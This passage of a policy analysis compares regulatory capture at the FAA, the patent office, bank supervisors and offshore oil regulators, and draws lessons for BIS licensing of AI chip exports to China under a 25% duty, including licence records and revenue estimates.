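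Lost expertise explains more of what happened at the FAA. When an agency delegates most of its certification work, its own engineers get less practice and find it harder to tell which parts the agency should keep. The international panel found that some FAA engineers had little experience with key technical aspects of the MAX. The inspector general had already warned in 2015, in *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process*, that the agency had no comprehensive way to work out how many people it needed to oversee delegation.

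Boeing's conflict of interest explains why the FAA stayed uninformed. People at Boeing knew about the ten-second reaction and the single sensor, and some of them worked in the unit that was supposed to represent the FAA. The FAA might still have found out if it had been strong enough to ask the right questions without their help, or if its reviewers had been independent of Boeing.

For chip exports, this means ending the 25% duty would not make a review independent if officials still got most of their information from the seller. But BIS's testing rule is stricter than ODA in one respect, because the laboratory cannot be part of the exporter.

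### What the safety record shows

The main argument for delegation is that flying became extremely safe under it. In the years before the panel's review, airliners worldwide had one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and American airlines had one passenger death in more than ten years. The MAX did far worse, with two fatal crashes by March 2019. At the worldwide rate, fewer than half a crash would be expected in a million flights, which is probably more than the MAX had made by then.

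The good record is weaker evidence for ODA than it looks. Most airliners flying in the 2010s had designs that regulators approved before the programme existed, when the FAA relied mainly on individual engineers it appointed itself. Much of the record is also due to pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control. The FAA certified the 787 and the MAX after Boeing's unit began work in 2009, and regulators had to ground both, the 787 in 2013 because of battery fires. Two aircraft are too few for a reliable comparison, but they are a better test of ODA than the worldwide average.

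Ending delegation would still be a mistake. The FAA could not quickly hire 1,500 engineers with Boeing's knowledge, and many of those it did hire would come from Boeing. The evidence supports having FAA staff review more of the novel and dangerous features and delegating routine findings, where an error is less likely to kill anyone.

### What Congress changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including systems that move the flight controls without the pilot's command. Before the FAA can delegate findings on a critical design feature, it has to check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. For MCAS, that would have meant checking Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

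Since January 2022, U.S. law has required the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer selects for its delegated certification unit. A related section bars supervisors from interfering with the unit members' work. Manufacturers still choose the candidates and pay them.

Congress ordered an expert panel to examine how well this worked and, according to the U.S. Code, reserved seats on it for unions representing pilots, assembly workers and the FAA's own engineers. In February 2024, the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that reduced opportunities for interference, but that the company could still retaliate against members through their salaries and their ranking for layoffs. The reform left this weakness in place because, although the FAA can reject poor candidates for the unit, it can't protect members' pay rises.

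The FAA does seem to have kept more of the difficult work. When it announced its approval of the smallest MAX in August 2026, the agency said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors (FAA, 2026). The review took almost a decade, partly because of problems with the engine's anti-ice system.

### The door plug and the return of Boeing's authority

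On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that factory workers had removed the panel for a repair and left out the four bolts that hold it in place. In June 2025 the board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers. It also faulted the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix repeated lapses in documenting the removal of parts.

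The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and had issued them itself ever since. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to fly, so the Alaska plane had passed a government check, and the accident did not result from delegating that final step. An inspector looking at a finished aircraft could not easily see that bolts were missing behind the cabin wall. By issuing the certificates itself, the FAA removed a conflict of interest from a step that was unlikely to catch this mistake, and used inspectors who might have watched the assembly line.

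The FAA gave the same reason for handing the work back. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks, which FAA (2025) said would free inspectors to watch critical assembly stages. After eight months of data, the agency found that both were reporting comparable production quality. FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could resume issuing certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026.

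The FAA was right to alternate weeks with Boeing, which gave it a useful comparison. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the agency was comparing the results, so its staff had a strong reason to be careful. Similar findings also show only that the two groups caught similar things, and both could have missed the same hidden defect.

The FAA has meanwhile raised the limit it put on MAX production after the door-plug accident, from 38 a month to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). In October it cleared the largest MAX for production after thousands of hours of test flights (OPB 2026, *FAA clears the way for airlines*). Boeing is also opening another 737 assembly line, but in late November it still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from that line (Johnsson and Ostrower 2026, *Boeing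 clears key regulatory hurdle*). Boeing's wider authority to make findings for the FAA, which the agency renewed for three years from June 2025, is up for renewal again in 2028.

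## Do agencies approve more when approvals pay them?

The US Patent and Trademark Office is a closer match for the chip duty than the FDA or the FAA, because it gets more than half of its patent income from fees that applicants owe only if it grants a patent. The FDA collects its application fee whatever it decides, and the FAA earns nothing from Boeing's sales.

### What a granted patent earns

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years from the application. Until 1991, fees covered about half of the US patent office's costs and taxpayers paid the rest. Congress then raised the fees by roughly 70% and made the office fund itself almost entirely from them. An applicant pays one fee on filing and another when the office grants the patent. To keep the patent in force, the owner pays renewal fees 3.5, 7.5 and 11.5 years after the grant.

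*Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2013) lists the patent fees for fiscal year 2011. A large company paid $1,090 on filing, $1,510 on grant, and $980, $2,480 and $4,110 for the three renewals. Examining an average application cost the patent office about $3,600. The office therefore lost about $2,500 on an application it rejected, but if it granted the patent and the owner paid every renewal, it collected $10,170, about $6,600 more than the examination cost. Individuals and small firms paid half as much at each stage.

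Patent officials who want a bigger budget for its own sake might lean towards granting patents all the time, as far as Congress let them. Those who only want to do the job well might lean that way only when fees failed to cover the office's costs. Both would favour the applications that would bring in the most fees. For example, an office that needed another $6,800 could raise it by granting one extra patent in a field where owners pay 90% of renewal fees, or nine in a field where they pay 10%, and a conscientious official would choose to grant just one.

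### Did the office grant more when it needed money?

Frakes and Wasserman obtained records of every application from 1983 to 2010 and sorted them into 37 fields of technology. They compared how much the grant rate changed after 1991 for applicants who pay a lot and for applicants who pay little, because a simple before-and-after comparison would also reflect changes in the quality of applications. Suppose the office granted 70% of large companies' applications and 65% of small firms' before the reform, and 72% and 61% afterwards. The gap grew from 5 points to 11, so the estimated effect would be 6 points. Lasting advantages of large companies, such as better lawyers, don't affect the estimate.

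The estimated gap was 6.4 percentage points in favour of large companies, against an average grant rate of about 70%. The true effect could plausibly be between 3 and 10 points. If the whole gap came from extra grants to large companies, it would amount to roughly 8,700 patents a year.

After 1991 the grant rate also rose by 6.8 percentage points in the quarter of fields where owners renewed most often, relative to the quarter where they renewed least. Renewal rates at the first deadline ranged from about 62% for amusement devices to 94% for semiconductors.

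The bias also grew when the office's finances worsened. Frakes and Wasserman scored those finances by comparing the income from granted patents with the cost of examining the applications still waiting. When the score fell by a quarter of its average, the gap between large and small applicants widened by about 4 points. They conclude that officials were conscientious but short of money, and did not simply want a bigger budget.

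Between 1991 and 2003 Congress regularly diverted some of the patent office's fees to other government programmes. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that, compared with before the reform, the gap in grant rates between large and small applicants was about 3 percentage points wider in those years and about 12 points wider after Congress largely stopped the practice. The office also had less money in the later years, which explains part of the difference. After accounting for that, they still found that the diversion narrowed the gap by about 6 points.

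This is good evidence that money influenced the office, although the size of the effect is less certain. The gap was not already growing before 1991. Frakes and Wasserman also checked whether the result arose because large companies had started to file fewer, better applications or because of new rules on software patents, and found that neither explained it. However, the gap opened several years after the reform and kept growing into the 2000s, when much else in the patent system was changing, so something other than fees could have helped large companies. The method also measures only how the office treated some applicants relative to others, not how many patents it should have refused.

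Frakes and Wasserman also looked at waiting times in a second article, *The Failed Promise of User Fees* (2014). When the patent office risked spending more than it collected, it granted patents for some technologies more often, more quickly or both. A shorter wait may be as valuable to a company as a more lenient decision, and outsiders are less likely to notice it.

### Has the patent office solved the problem?

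The most direct reply is *Framework for Analysis of U.S. Patent Fee Structure Options* (de Rassenfosse and Jaffe 2024), a study that the patent office paid for. The two economists doubt that the office's need for money could influence examiners. By law, an examiner must allow an application unless it fails a specific legal requirement, and none of those requirements concerns the size of the fee. The economists also argue that the problem has gone away because Congress let the office set its own fees in 2011. An office short of money can now raise its fees, which works faster than granting more patents and waiting years for the renewal fees.

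Examiners use more judgement than the first argument implies. The law requires that an invention not be obvious to a skilled person, and two careful examiners can disagree about whether it is. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that managers could pass the pressure on to examiners, since the office groups them by technology, or that examiners might fear losing overtime when income falls. They cite a former examiner who recalled that the office encouraged grants when it was reporting low fee income. This is weak evidence, and they did not set out to test how the pressure reaches examiners.

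The second argument is better, but the power to set fees has not stopped the office's backlog of unexamined applications from growing. The backlog, which Frakes and Wasserman treat as a sign of financial strain, grew by 45% between 2020 and January 2025, to 837,928, according to USPTO's *2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026). The office could set its own fees throughout that period. Wasserman (2012) had warned that the first fee schedule it proposed under the new power still left it dependent on income from granted patents. Congress has since increased the discount for small firms from 50% to 60%, so a large company now pays two and a half times as much as a small one, up from twice as much.

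Congress also gave the office this power only until September 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Fee Report* (2025), so the reply still holds only if Congress has extended the power. The office's director, Squires (2026), has asked Congress for authority to spend all the fees the office expects to collect. That would help the office reduce its backlog but keep its budget tied to the patents it grants.

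### Banks that could choose their supervisor

Bank supervisors inspect and rate banks rather than approve or reject products. Ratings run from 1, the best, to 5, and a poor one can lead to higher insurance premiums and orders to change how the bank does business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervised national banks and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised federal savings banks, known as thrifts. Both agencies were funded by fees they charged these banks.

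A bank could also switch to another type of charter and pay a different supervisor instead. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction* argued in 2009 that this made the two agencies reluctant to act against banks, which they had come to see as customers. The centre was then campaigning for a new consumer agency, so it had reason to portray the existing ones badly.

Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched regulators. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Countrywide Tells OCC It Wants to Become a Thrift* reported that the company said it had decided to do so after months of strategic analysis. The economist Dean Baker wrote in *Post Uncovers Countrywide's Regulator Shopping* that it moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 to get less scrutiny of its lending.

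The OTS had even more to lose if Washington Mutual changed its charter. The bank was the largest institution the agency oversaw, with $300 billion in assets, and its fees paid for 12% to 15% of the agency's budget, as Senator Carl Levin told a U.S. Senate hearing in April 2010. Without those fees, the OTS might have had to cut about one job in seven or eight.

Examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision found more than 500 deficiencies at Washington Mutual, according to *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*, The Regulatory Review's summary of a 2011 report by Senate staff. The agency still rated the bank satisfactory until 2008 and never took formal enforcement action. It relied largely on the bank's own system to track whether the bank had fixed the problems, according to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory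 Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010).

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails, took a harsher view. It asked every year from 2005 to 2008 to do its own examination of Washington Mutual, and the OTS resisted. Under an agreement between the agencies, the FDIC had to show that the bank was high-risk before it could get access, but it needed access to find out how risky the bank was. In 2008 it pressed for a rating of 4, which was worse than the 3 the OTS wanted to keep. The OTS agreed to the 4 seven days before the bank failed that September.

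The OTS and the FDIC were judging the same bank, but the OTS received the bank's fees and the FDIC would have had to cover its losses. InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu* reported that Levin called the funding arrangement a "clear conflict of interest".

It is hard to say how much the fees mattered, because we can't observe how the OTS would have acted without them. Washington Mutual's lending looked much safer while house prices were rising, and officials who believed in cooperating with banks might have been just as lenient if taxes had funded the agency. The inspectors general recommended better tracking of problems and more independence for the FDIC, but did not recommend changing how the OTS was funded. The case does show that a supervisor can know about a danger for years without acting on it. Congress abolished the OTS in 2010.

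### The same bank under two examiners

State-chartered banks offer a fairer comparison. State and federal examiners take turns supervising many of them on a schedule set by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses these rotations to compare the ratings each bank received from state and federal examiners.

This design rules out the most obvious objections. A weak bank cannot choose the more lenient examiner, and because each bank is compared with itself, differences in bank quality between states do not affect the result. State and federal examiners also apply the same rules.

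Seru's *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* reports that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. One version of *Inconsistent Regulators* finds that banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and more capital while federal examiners were in charge. Probably many of those loans were already bad and the federal examiners made the banks admit it.

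States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures, but this is weaker evidence that leniency does harm, because the rotation does not determine which states have lenient supervisors. A state in economic trouble might have both more failures and officials who hesitate to make things worse for local banks.

The rotation shows that the choice of examiner changes the rating, but not why. Fees are one possible reason, because state supervisors are generally funded by the banks they oversee, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge state banks for routine examinations. But state officials may also worry more about local jobs and lending, or have fewer and less experienced staff. To isolate the effect of fees, a study would need to compare banks that pay different fees but are otherwise similar.

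### How much of this applies to the chip duty?

The patent office's bias toward approval came from its own need for money. BIS is funded by appropriations and never receives the duty on chip sales, so approving them doesn't add to its budget. The patent office's bias was much smaller when Congress kept even part of its fees. The government keeps all of the chip duty, so the effect on the licensing office itself should be small.

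That would change if Congress let BIS keep the duty. At the $15,000 a month assumed earlier for each official, BIS's 600 staff cost about $108 million a year. The estimated $4.4 billion duty on the chips approved by May 2026 is about 40 times that. Nvidia would probably pay most of the duty, which would make BIS far more dependent on one company than the OTS was on Washington Mutual.

The studies provide less evidence about presidents and members of Congress. When Congress kept patent fees, it had a financial reason to want more patents, yet the bias toward granting them was weaker in those years. This is mildly reassuring, but patents are a poor guide to how politicians behave when the sums are large. At the 2011 rates, the $50 million duty on a single consignment of 10,000 chips would equal the fees after grant from about 5,500 patents renewed for their full term. The H200 duty was large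 enough to be worth a president's time, unlike the fees from any one patent.

BIS also does not need to be lenient to keep Nvidia as a payer, since exporters cannot change regulators as Countrywide did.

The bank rotations suggest that decisions can depend heavily on who makes them, even when the rules are the same. The Commerce Department also promotes American exports, while the Defense Department's main concern is the Chinese military. If the two differ as much as state and federal bank examiners did, giving Defense the final say on chip licences could change more decisions than abolishing the duty would.

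## How well have states regulated offshore oil while earning money from it?

Offshore oil is a closer parallel to the chip duty than patents or banking. A government decides which companies may drill under its waters, judges whether they drill safely, and takes a share of the value of the oil. In American federal waters, companies bid for a lease on an area of seabed and then usually pay a royalty of an eighth to a fifth of the value of what they produce. Like the chip duty, the royalty grows with volume, and the officials who inspect the rigs receive none of it.

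An oil blowout stops production and so cuts royalties, which gives the government a financial reason to prevent one. The government has no such financial reason to keep a chip out of a military laboratory, because the Treasury loses no money when a chip ends up there.

### One agency for leases, royalties and rigs

Between 1982 and 2010, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed, collected the royalties and inspected the rigs. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* traces this arrangement to the US Geological Survey's earlier failure to collect all the royalties owed. A government commission accused the Survey of losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Interior Secretary James Watt responded by creating MMS. Congress's auditors and the House Appropriations Committee supported combining these jobs in one agency, and most critics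 complained only that Watt had not also given it control of drilling on land.

The agency brought in far more than it cost. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), offshore leasing became the second-largest source of federal revenue, a distant second to taxes. After the 2010 disaster, the Obama administration asked Congress for an extra $66 million for the agency. Carrigan describes this as a 36% increase, so the original request must have been about $183 million, only part of it for safety. The winning bids in a single lease sale in June 2012 came to $1.7 billion, more than nine times the original request.

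### What the inquiries found

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil spilled into the sea. *A New Horizon* (2010), by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General, gives the most detailed account of the regulator's weaknesses. It draws on interviews with more than 140 employees and a survey of nearly 400.

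In the Gulf, 55 inspectors covered more than 3,000 production facilities, while five inspectors covered 23 on the Pacific coast. Fewer than 3% of Gulf inspections were unannounced, partly because Coast Guard security rules required notice, compared with 92% in the Pacific. Only 39% of the inspectors surveyed thought they had enough training, and some relied on company staff to explain the equipment they were inspecting.

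The engineers who approved changes to wells were also overloaded. Requests to the New Orleans office rose by 71% between 2005 and 2009, and one engineer estimated a backlog of 400 requests. Some companies tried a different district office when the first would not approve a request, much as Countrywide moved to a new bank supervisor. A fifth of the drilling permits that the Gulf office had approved since 2005 exempted the company from at least one rule, and engineers had granted some exemptions without the required justification. Several exemptions let companies test their blind shear rams, which are meant to cut the drill pipe and seal a well in an emergency, every 14 days instead of every seven.

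Fines gave companies little reason to comply. The law capped them at $35,000 per violation per day, which could be cheaper than stopping production to fix the problem.

These findings show that the regulator was weak, but not that its weakness caused bad approvals. The acting inspector general, Mary Kendall, said her office had found no evidence that the heavy workload led engineers to approve improper applications, only that it made mistakes more likely.

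The inspector general had also found serious misconduct at MMS before the disaster. Carrigan describes a 2008 investigation of employees who sold oil that the government had accepted in place of cash royalties. Nine had taken gifts from the industry, and two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. But they worked in the revenue division, which operated mainly from Colorado and did not inspect rigs.

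Inspectors also faced personal pressure. Company staff told them that someone would lose a bonus or a job over a violation. One inspector refused to inspect a platform after he arrived and found that the company had flown in his brother to act as its compliance officer. In a separate report in May 2010, the inspector general found that some inspectors in Louisiana had accepted gifts, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company.

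### Was revenue to blame?

According to *Deep Water*, the report of the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, demand for lease revenue and industry pressure for faster permits led the Minerals Management Service (MMS) to put revenue and permitting ahead of safety. The commission also found that between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both.

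That comparison is good evidence that something was wrong in the United States, but weak evidence that revenue was the cause, because Britain and Norway also earned money from oil. The commission inferred the role of revenue from the agency's history and incentives. Neither the commission nor the inspector general traced a particular decision about BP's well to a desire for revenue.

The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, also concluded that MMS had emphasised revenue over safety. But its cited source for this is a statement by a member of Congress at a hearing three months after the explosion.

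Carrigan's evidence suggests politicians mostly wanted more drilling. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many deepwater leases to encourage exploration, which a government interested only in revenue would have been less likely to do. The government recovered some of the money, since leases without royalties are worth more to bidders and record sales followed in 1997 and 1998. Congress also lost interest in safety. MMS staff testified at 22 hearings substantially about offshore regulation between 1982 and 1995, but at only one between 1996 and 2009. By March 2010, Gallup found that more Americans would prioritize energy production over the environment than the reverse.

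The same agency collected revenue and regulated safety on both coasts, so combining those roles can't by itself explain why the Gulf had so few inspectors for its size. Revenue could still have mattered, because most of the oil came from the Gulf and stricter inspections there would have delayed more production.

Congress could have paid for several times as many inspectors in the Gulf without noticeably reducing what the government earned. Matching the Pacific's ratio would have taken about 670 inspectors. At the $15,000 a month assumed earlier for a licensing official, they would have cost about $120 million a year, or 7% of the bids in the 2012 sale. The Gulf probably did not need that many, since many of its platforms produced little and posed less risk.

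### Splitting the agency and merging it again

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup of the Minerals Management Service a month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. By late 2011, the Office of Natural Resources Revenue collected revenue, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement oversaw safety.

Carrigan found that the split had little effect on how the staff of the three bodies worked together. The Chemical Safety Board thought the split had not gone far enough. The leasing and safety bureaus still reported to the same assistant secretary, and the head of the safety bureau was three levels below the Interior Secretary, just as the head of MMS had been. Within two years of the disaster, members of Congress were pressing the safety bureau to approve drilling permits faster. Britain had separated the two functions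 more fully in 1991, after the Piper Alpha platform disaster, by moving offshore safety from its energy department to its workplace safety regulator.

The GAO reported in 2016 that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations, environmental compliance work and enforcement. The bureau still relied on some policies from before the disaster. The split therefore did not remove the problems the inquiries had found, although the government introduced stricter rules on well design, blowout prevention and safety management. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (November 2026) recommends that the Interior Department do more to ensure that it and the industry are prepared to respond to spills.

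On 10 July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum partly reversed the split. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* merged the leasing and safety bureaus into one agency but kept the revenue office separate to avoid conflicts of interest. The department argues that the merger will remove duplicate management and computer systems, and that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies, not the structure of MMS.

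The companies made the fatal mistakes, but the commission also called the causes systemic and said that a similar disaster could happen again without reform of both industry practice and government policy. The department's account omits this part of the conclusion. The companies' mistakes do not clear the regulator, because a safety regulator's job is to catch such mistakes.

Staffing may matter more than the merger. *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that both bureaus had already lost scores of employees by April 2026. The administration wants to cut their combined staff by another 20%, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, while a House spending bill would cut the safety bureau's budget by 11%. Some reduction could be reasonable because there are fewer offshore structures to inspect than there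 used to be (nearly 1,300 at the end of 2025), but the new agency is also taking on seabed mining.

In the order, the department promised that the safety reforms made since the disaster would remain in force. Less than four weeks later it proposed easing a separate set of safety requirements for Arctic drilling, the administration's second attempt to do so (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*). In late August, the merged agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, announced that he was leaving. His next employer is Halliburton, the company that cemented BP's well (Patteson, 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). His move is a reminder that officials can have a personal stake in good relations with an industry even if they never handle its payments, though it does not show that he favoured Halliburton in office.

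### Norway's separate safety authority

Norway depends on oil money far more than the United States does. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, owns direct stakes in many fields and holds most of the shares in Equinor, the country's largest producer. If earning money from an industry were enough to ruin its safety regulation, Norway's should be among the worst.

In 2004 Norway moved safety regulation out of the directorate that manages its oil resources and into a new Petroleum Safety Authority, which answered to the labour ministry. The oil ministry continued to award licences. An official who shut down an unsafe platform would therefore not be working for the ministry that wanted more drilling.

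States have had mixed results. The Office of the Auditor General of Norway's *Investigation of the PSA's follow-up of health, safety and environment*, published in January 2019, mainly covers 2013 to 2017. The auditors found that the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA) generally followed up well on accidents and reports of concern. But in the cases they studied, its supervision had little effect on how companies managed safety. It had also approved the start-up of Goliat, an oil platform in the Barents Sea, before the platform's safety had been properly ensured. The auditors told the labour ministry to make sure that the PSA checked whether companies fixed violations and used tougher penalties when they did not. The US Minerals Management Service (MMS) had much the same weaknesses.

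Environmentalists had asked for the audit of Norway's oil safety regulator. NewsInEnglish.no's *Auditor slams oil safety regulator* (2019) reports that the audit came out just as the oil ministry awarded a record number of new licences. Although separate agencies handled licensing and safety, the government still expanded the industry faster than some people thought the regulator could handle.

Anne Myhrvold, director general of Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority (now the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority), said that the auditors' criticism was tough to read, according to the authority's *Honestly speaking*. A government white paper had concluded the year before that the safety system worked well and should be kept, according to the authority's *Annual Report PSA 2019*. The auditors were more independent than the government, but they looked closely at only a handful of cases, including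 one serious incident, so they may have seen the authority at its worst. Their most telling criticism is that the labour ministry did not collect the information it needed to judge whether the authority was effective, which makes it hard to put much weight on the white paper's conclusion.

### Revenue, structure or staffing?

Oil revenue alone is unlikely to explain the failures of offshore regulation in the United States, because Norway earned more from oil relative to its size and still had a regulator that its auditors praised in part. Combining revenue collection and safety in one agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), does not explain much either. The revenue and safety staff worked in different places under different managers, and separating the two functions changed little.

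The best-supported explanation is that a small, poorly trained staff oversaw a technically difficult industry while voters and politicians wanted more oil. Revenue probably added to the pressure to produce more. It may have done the most harm by making politicians content with the agency, since the money kept arriving whether or not anyone hired more inspectors.

Two cases are too few to show whether a separate authority improves safety. Norway has far fewer platforms, stronger unions and a different approach to safety law. It also saves most of its oil income in a national fund and spends only a small part each year, so a delayed project doesn't immediately leave the budget short. Any of these differences could explain its better offshore safety record. The audit covers only the years after 2004, so it can't show whether creating the separate authority helped.

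Disasters are also too rare to be a good measure of a regulator. Offshore operations in American federal waters spilled about 121,000 barrels between 1975 and 2009, and the Deepwater Horizon well spilled more than 40 times that in three months. MMS would have looked like a success in March 2010, the month before the blowout. A long period without a disaster in Norway would likewise be weak evidence that its system works, as would a few years of chip sales without one.

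The 2026 merger might have been a useful test, because it reunites leasing and safety regulation but keeps revenue collection separate. But the administration is also cutting staff and proposing looser rules, so if accidents increase, researchers will struggle to tell which change caused it.

Chip licensing already has the separation that Burgum kept between revenue collection and regulation, since BIS never handles the duty. It lacks the separation that Norway made between regulation and promotion, because the Commerce Secretary is responsible for both promoting American exports and refusing dangerous ones. BIS also faces the problem that hurt MMS most, a shortage of skilled people to check what companies tell it, and its inspectors would have to do much of that checking inside China.

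## Has the money changed decisions on AI chips so far?

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to release records of what Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell to China between December 2025 and May 2026, which gave outsiders their first detailed look at chip licensing. The government normally keeps licence applications confidential, but ECRA allows disclosure when secrecy would be against the national interest.

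### What the licence records show

BIS approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to sell, or 26%, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, took this to mean that officials were not approving everything "willy nilly". Gregory Meeks, the House panel's senior Democrat, said BIS seemed to have approved the sales with little scrutiny. The percentage doesn't show who is right, because officials could have approved 26% of the chips without reviewing the requests carefully. Companies can also ask for more chips than they expect to get, and some requests may still have been waiting in May.

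The four buyers on the Pentagon's list accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%: 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. The Pentagon added some of them only after BIS had cleared their licences, so the figure overstates how many chips officials approved for companies already on the list. Being on the list doesn't by itself stop a company from buying American chips.

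The committee also said that every application from Nvidia and AMD listed the risk of diversion as "low", meaning the chips were unlikely to end up with someone other than the approved buyer. It isn't clear whether the companies or BIS officials assigned the ratings. The companies would have had an obvious reason to call their own customers low-risk. If officials assigned the ratings, the lack of variation meant they didn't help in deciding which chips to approve.

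Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and connections to companies under national security sanctions. Mast left open whether BIS had approved any sales involving them. If it had, its mistake was probably to trust Nvidia's account of its customers, as the FAA trusted Boeing. But nothing in the records links that trust to the duty, and an understaffed agency that collected no duty could make the same mistake.

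Commerce defends its decisions by citing the conditions in the January rule, and a BIS spokesperson said that several agencies take part in each decision. How much their participation matters depends on the weight Commerce gives their views, and an earlier press account said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, sometimes pushed H200 approvals through over their objections.

The same account described Kessler as speeding up the approvals. Nvidia's spokesperson, John Rizzo, says the process took more than half a year, several times the 30 days Congress expects. Both accounts could be true if the reviews were slow until Kessler stepped in. In either case, the companies get no promise of a quick answer in return for the duty, so the pressure did not come from the kind of deadline that seems to have hurt drug reviews.

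### Approved chips and delivered chips

In February 2026 Nvidia announced that it had a licence to export a small number of H200s to China. Bloomberg Law noted in *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) that Beijing might not let them in. On 11 May the licence records still listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped". Kessler told Congress on 14 July that deliveries had begun but that the quantity was "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

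Sales then picked up, apparently to Nvidia's surprise. The company's forecast for the quarter to 25 October assumed no data centre computing revenue from China, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). It sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data centre products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave that figure on a 17 November call and said the company had stopped shipping these products, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia can easily do without these sales, which were about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue it reported for the quarter (Nvidia, 2026).

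For most of the year, Beijing limited the trade more than Washington did. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a July report that Chinese officials had told companies they could buy limited quantities of H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. That is less than a quarter of what BIS had approved by May. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each by early November.

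The same article reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Its licensed Hopper sales to China since the first deliveries total at most $3.3 billion, or only about $5,500 for each of those chips. Nvidia may not yet have counted chips in storage as sold, the article's two anonymous sources may have had the number wrong, or many of the chips may have reached Hong Kong without a licence. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips need a licence to go there.

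### What the government could have earned

The government does not appear to have published how much duty it has collected on these chips, but a range can be estimated.

| Basis for the estimate | Value of chips | Duty at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| All chips approved by May, at $25,000 each | $22.0 billion | $5.5 billion |
| The same chips at $20,000 each | $17.6 billion | $4.4 billion |
| H200 licences approved by July, as reported by Legis1 | about $10 billion | about $2.5 billion |
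| Nvidia's reported sales from May to October | up to $3.3 billion | up to $0.8 billion |

The first two rows depend on an assumed price. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, puts the H200 licences at roughly $10 billion, or about $11,400 for each chip approved by May. Either the chips are cheaper than the estimates assume or the $10 billion leaves out some licences, such as AMD's.

The last row is closest to what the government could have collected. Hopper sales to China were less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, so the duty on them was under $223 million. The following quarter's $2.4 billion in sales would have brought in up to $600 million in duty. Both duty figures may be too high, because importers can legitimately declare less than the final sale price and some of the Hopper sales may have been weaker chips that owe no duty. AMD's sales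 would add to the total, as would the chips in Hong Kong if they came through the United States. At $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would have brought in $3.75 billion, far more than the duty on Nvidia's reported sales.

BIS's budget is small by comparison. In July Kessler asked Congress to raise it by $215 million, from about $235 million to $450 million. He said his enforcement unit was "overburdened" and that the increase would let him hire more than 300 enforcement officers. At the $15,000 a month assumed earlier for a licensing official, 300 officers would cost $54 million a year, less than 7% of the most that the duty on Nvidia's reported sales could have raised.

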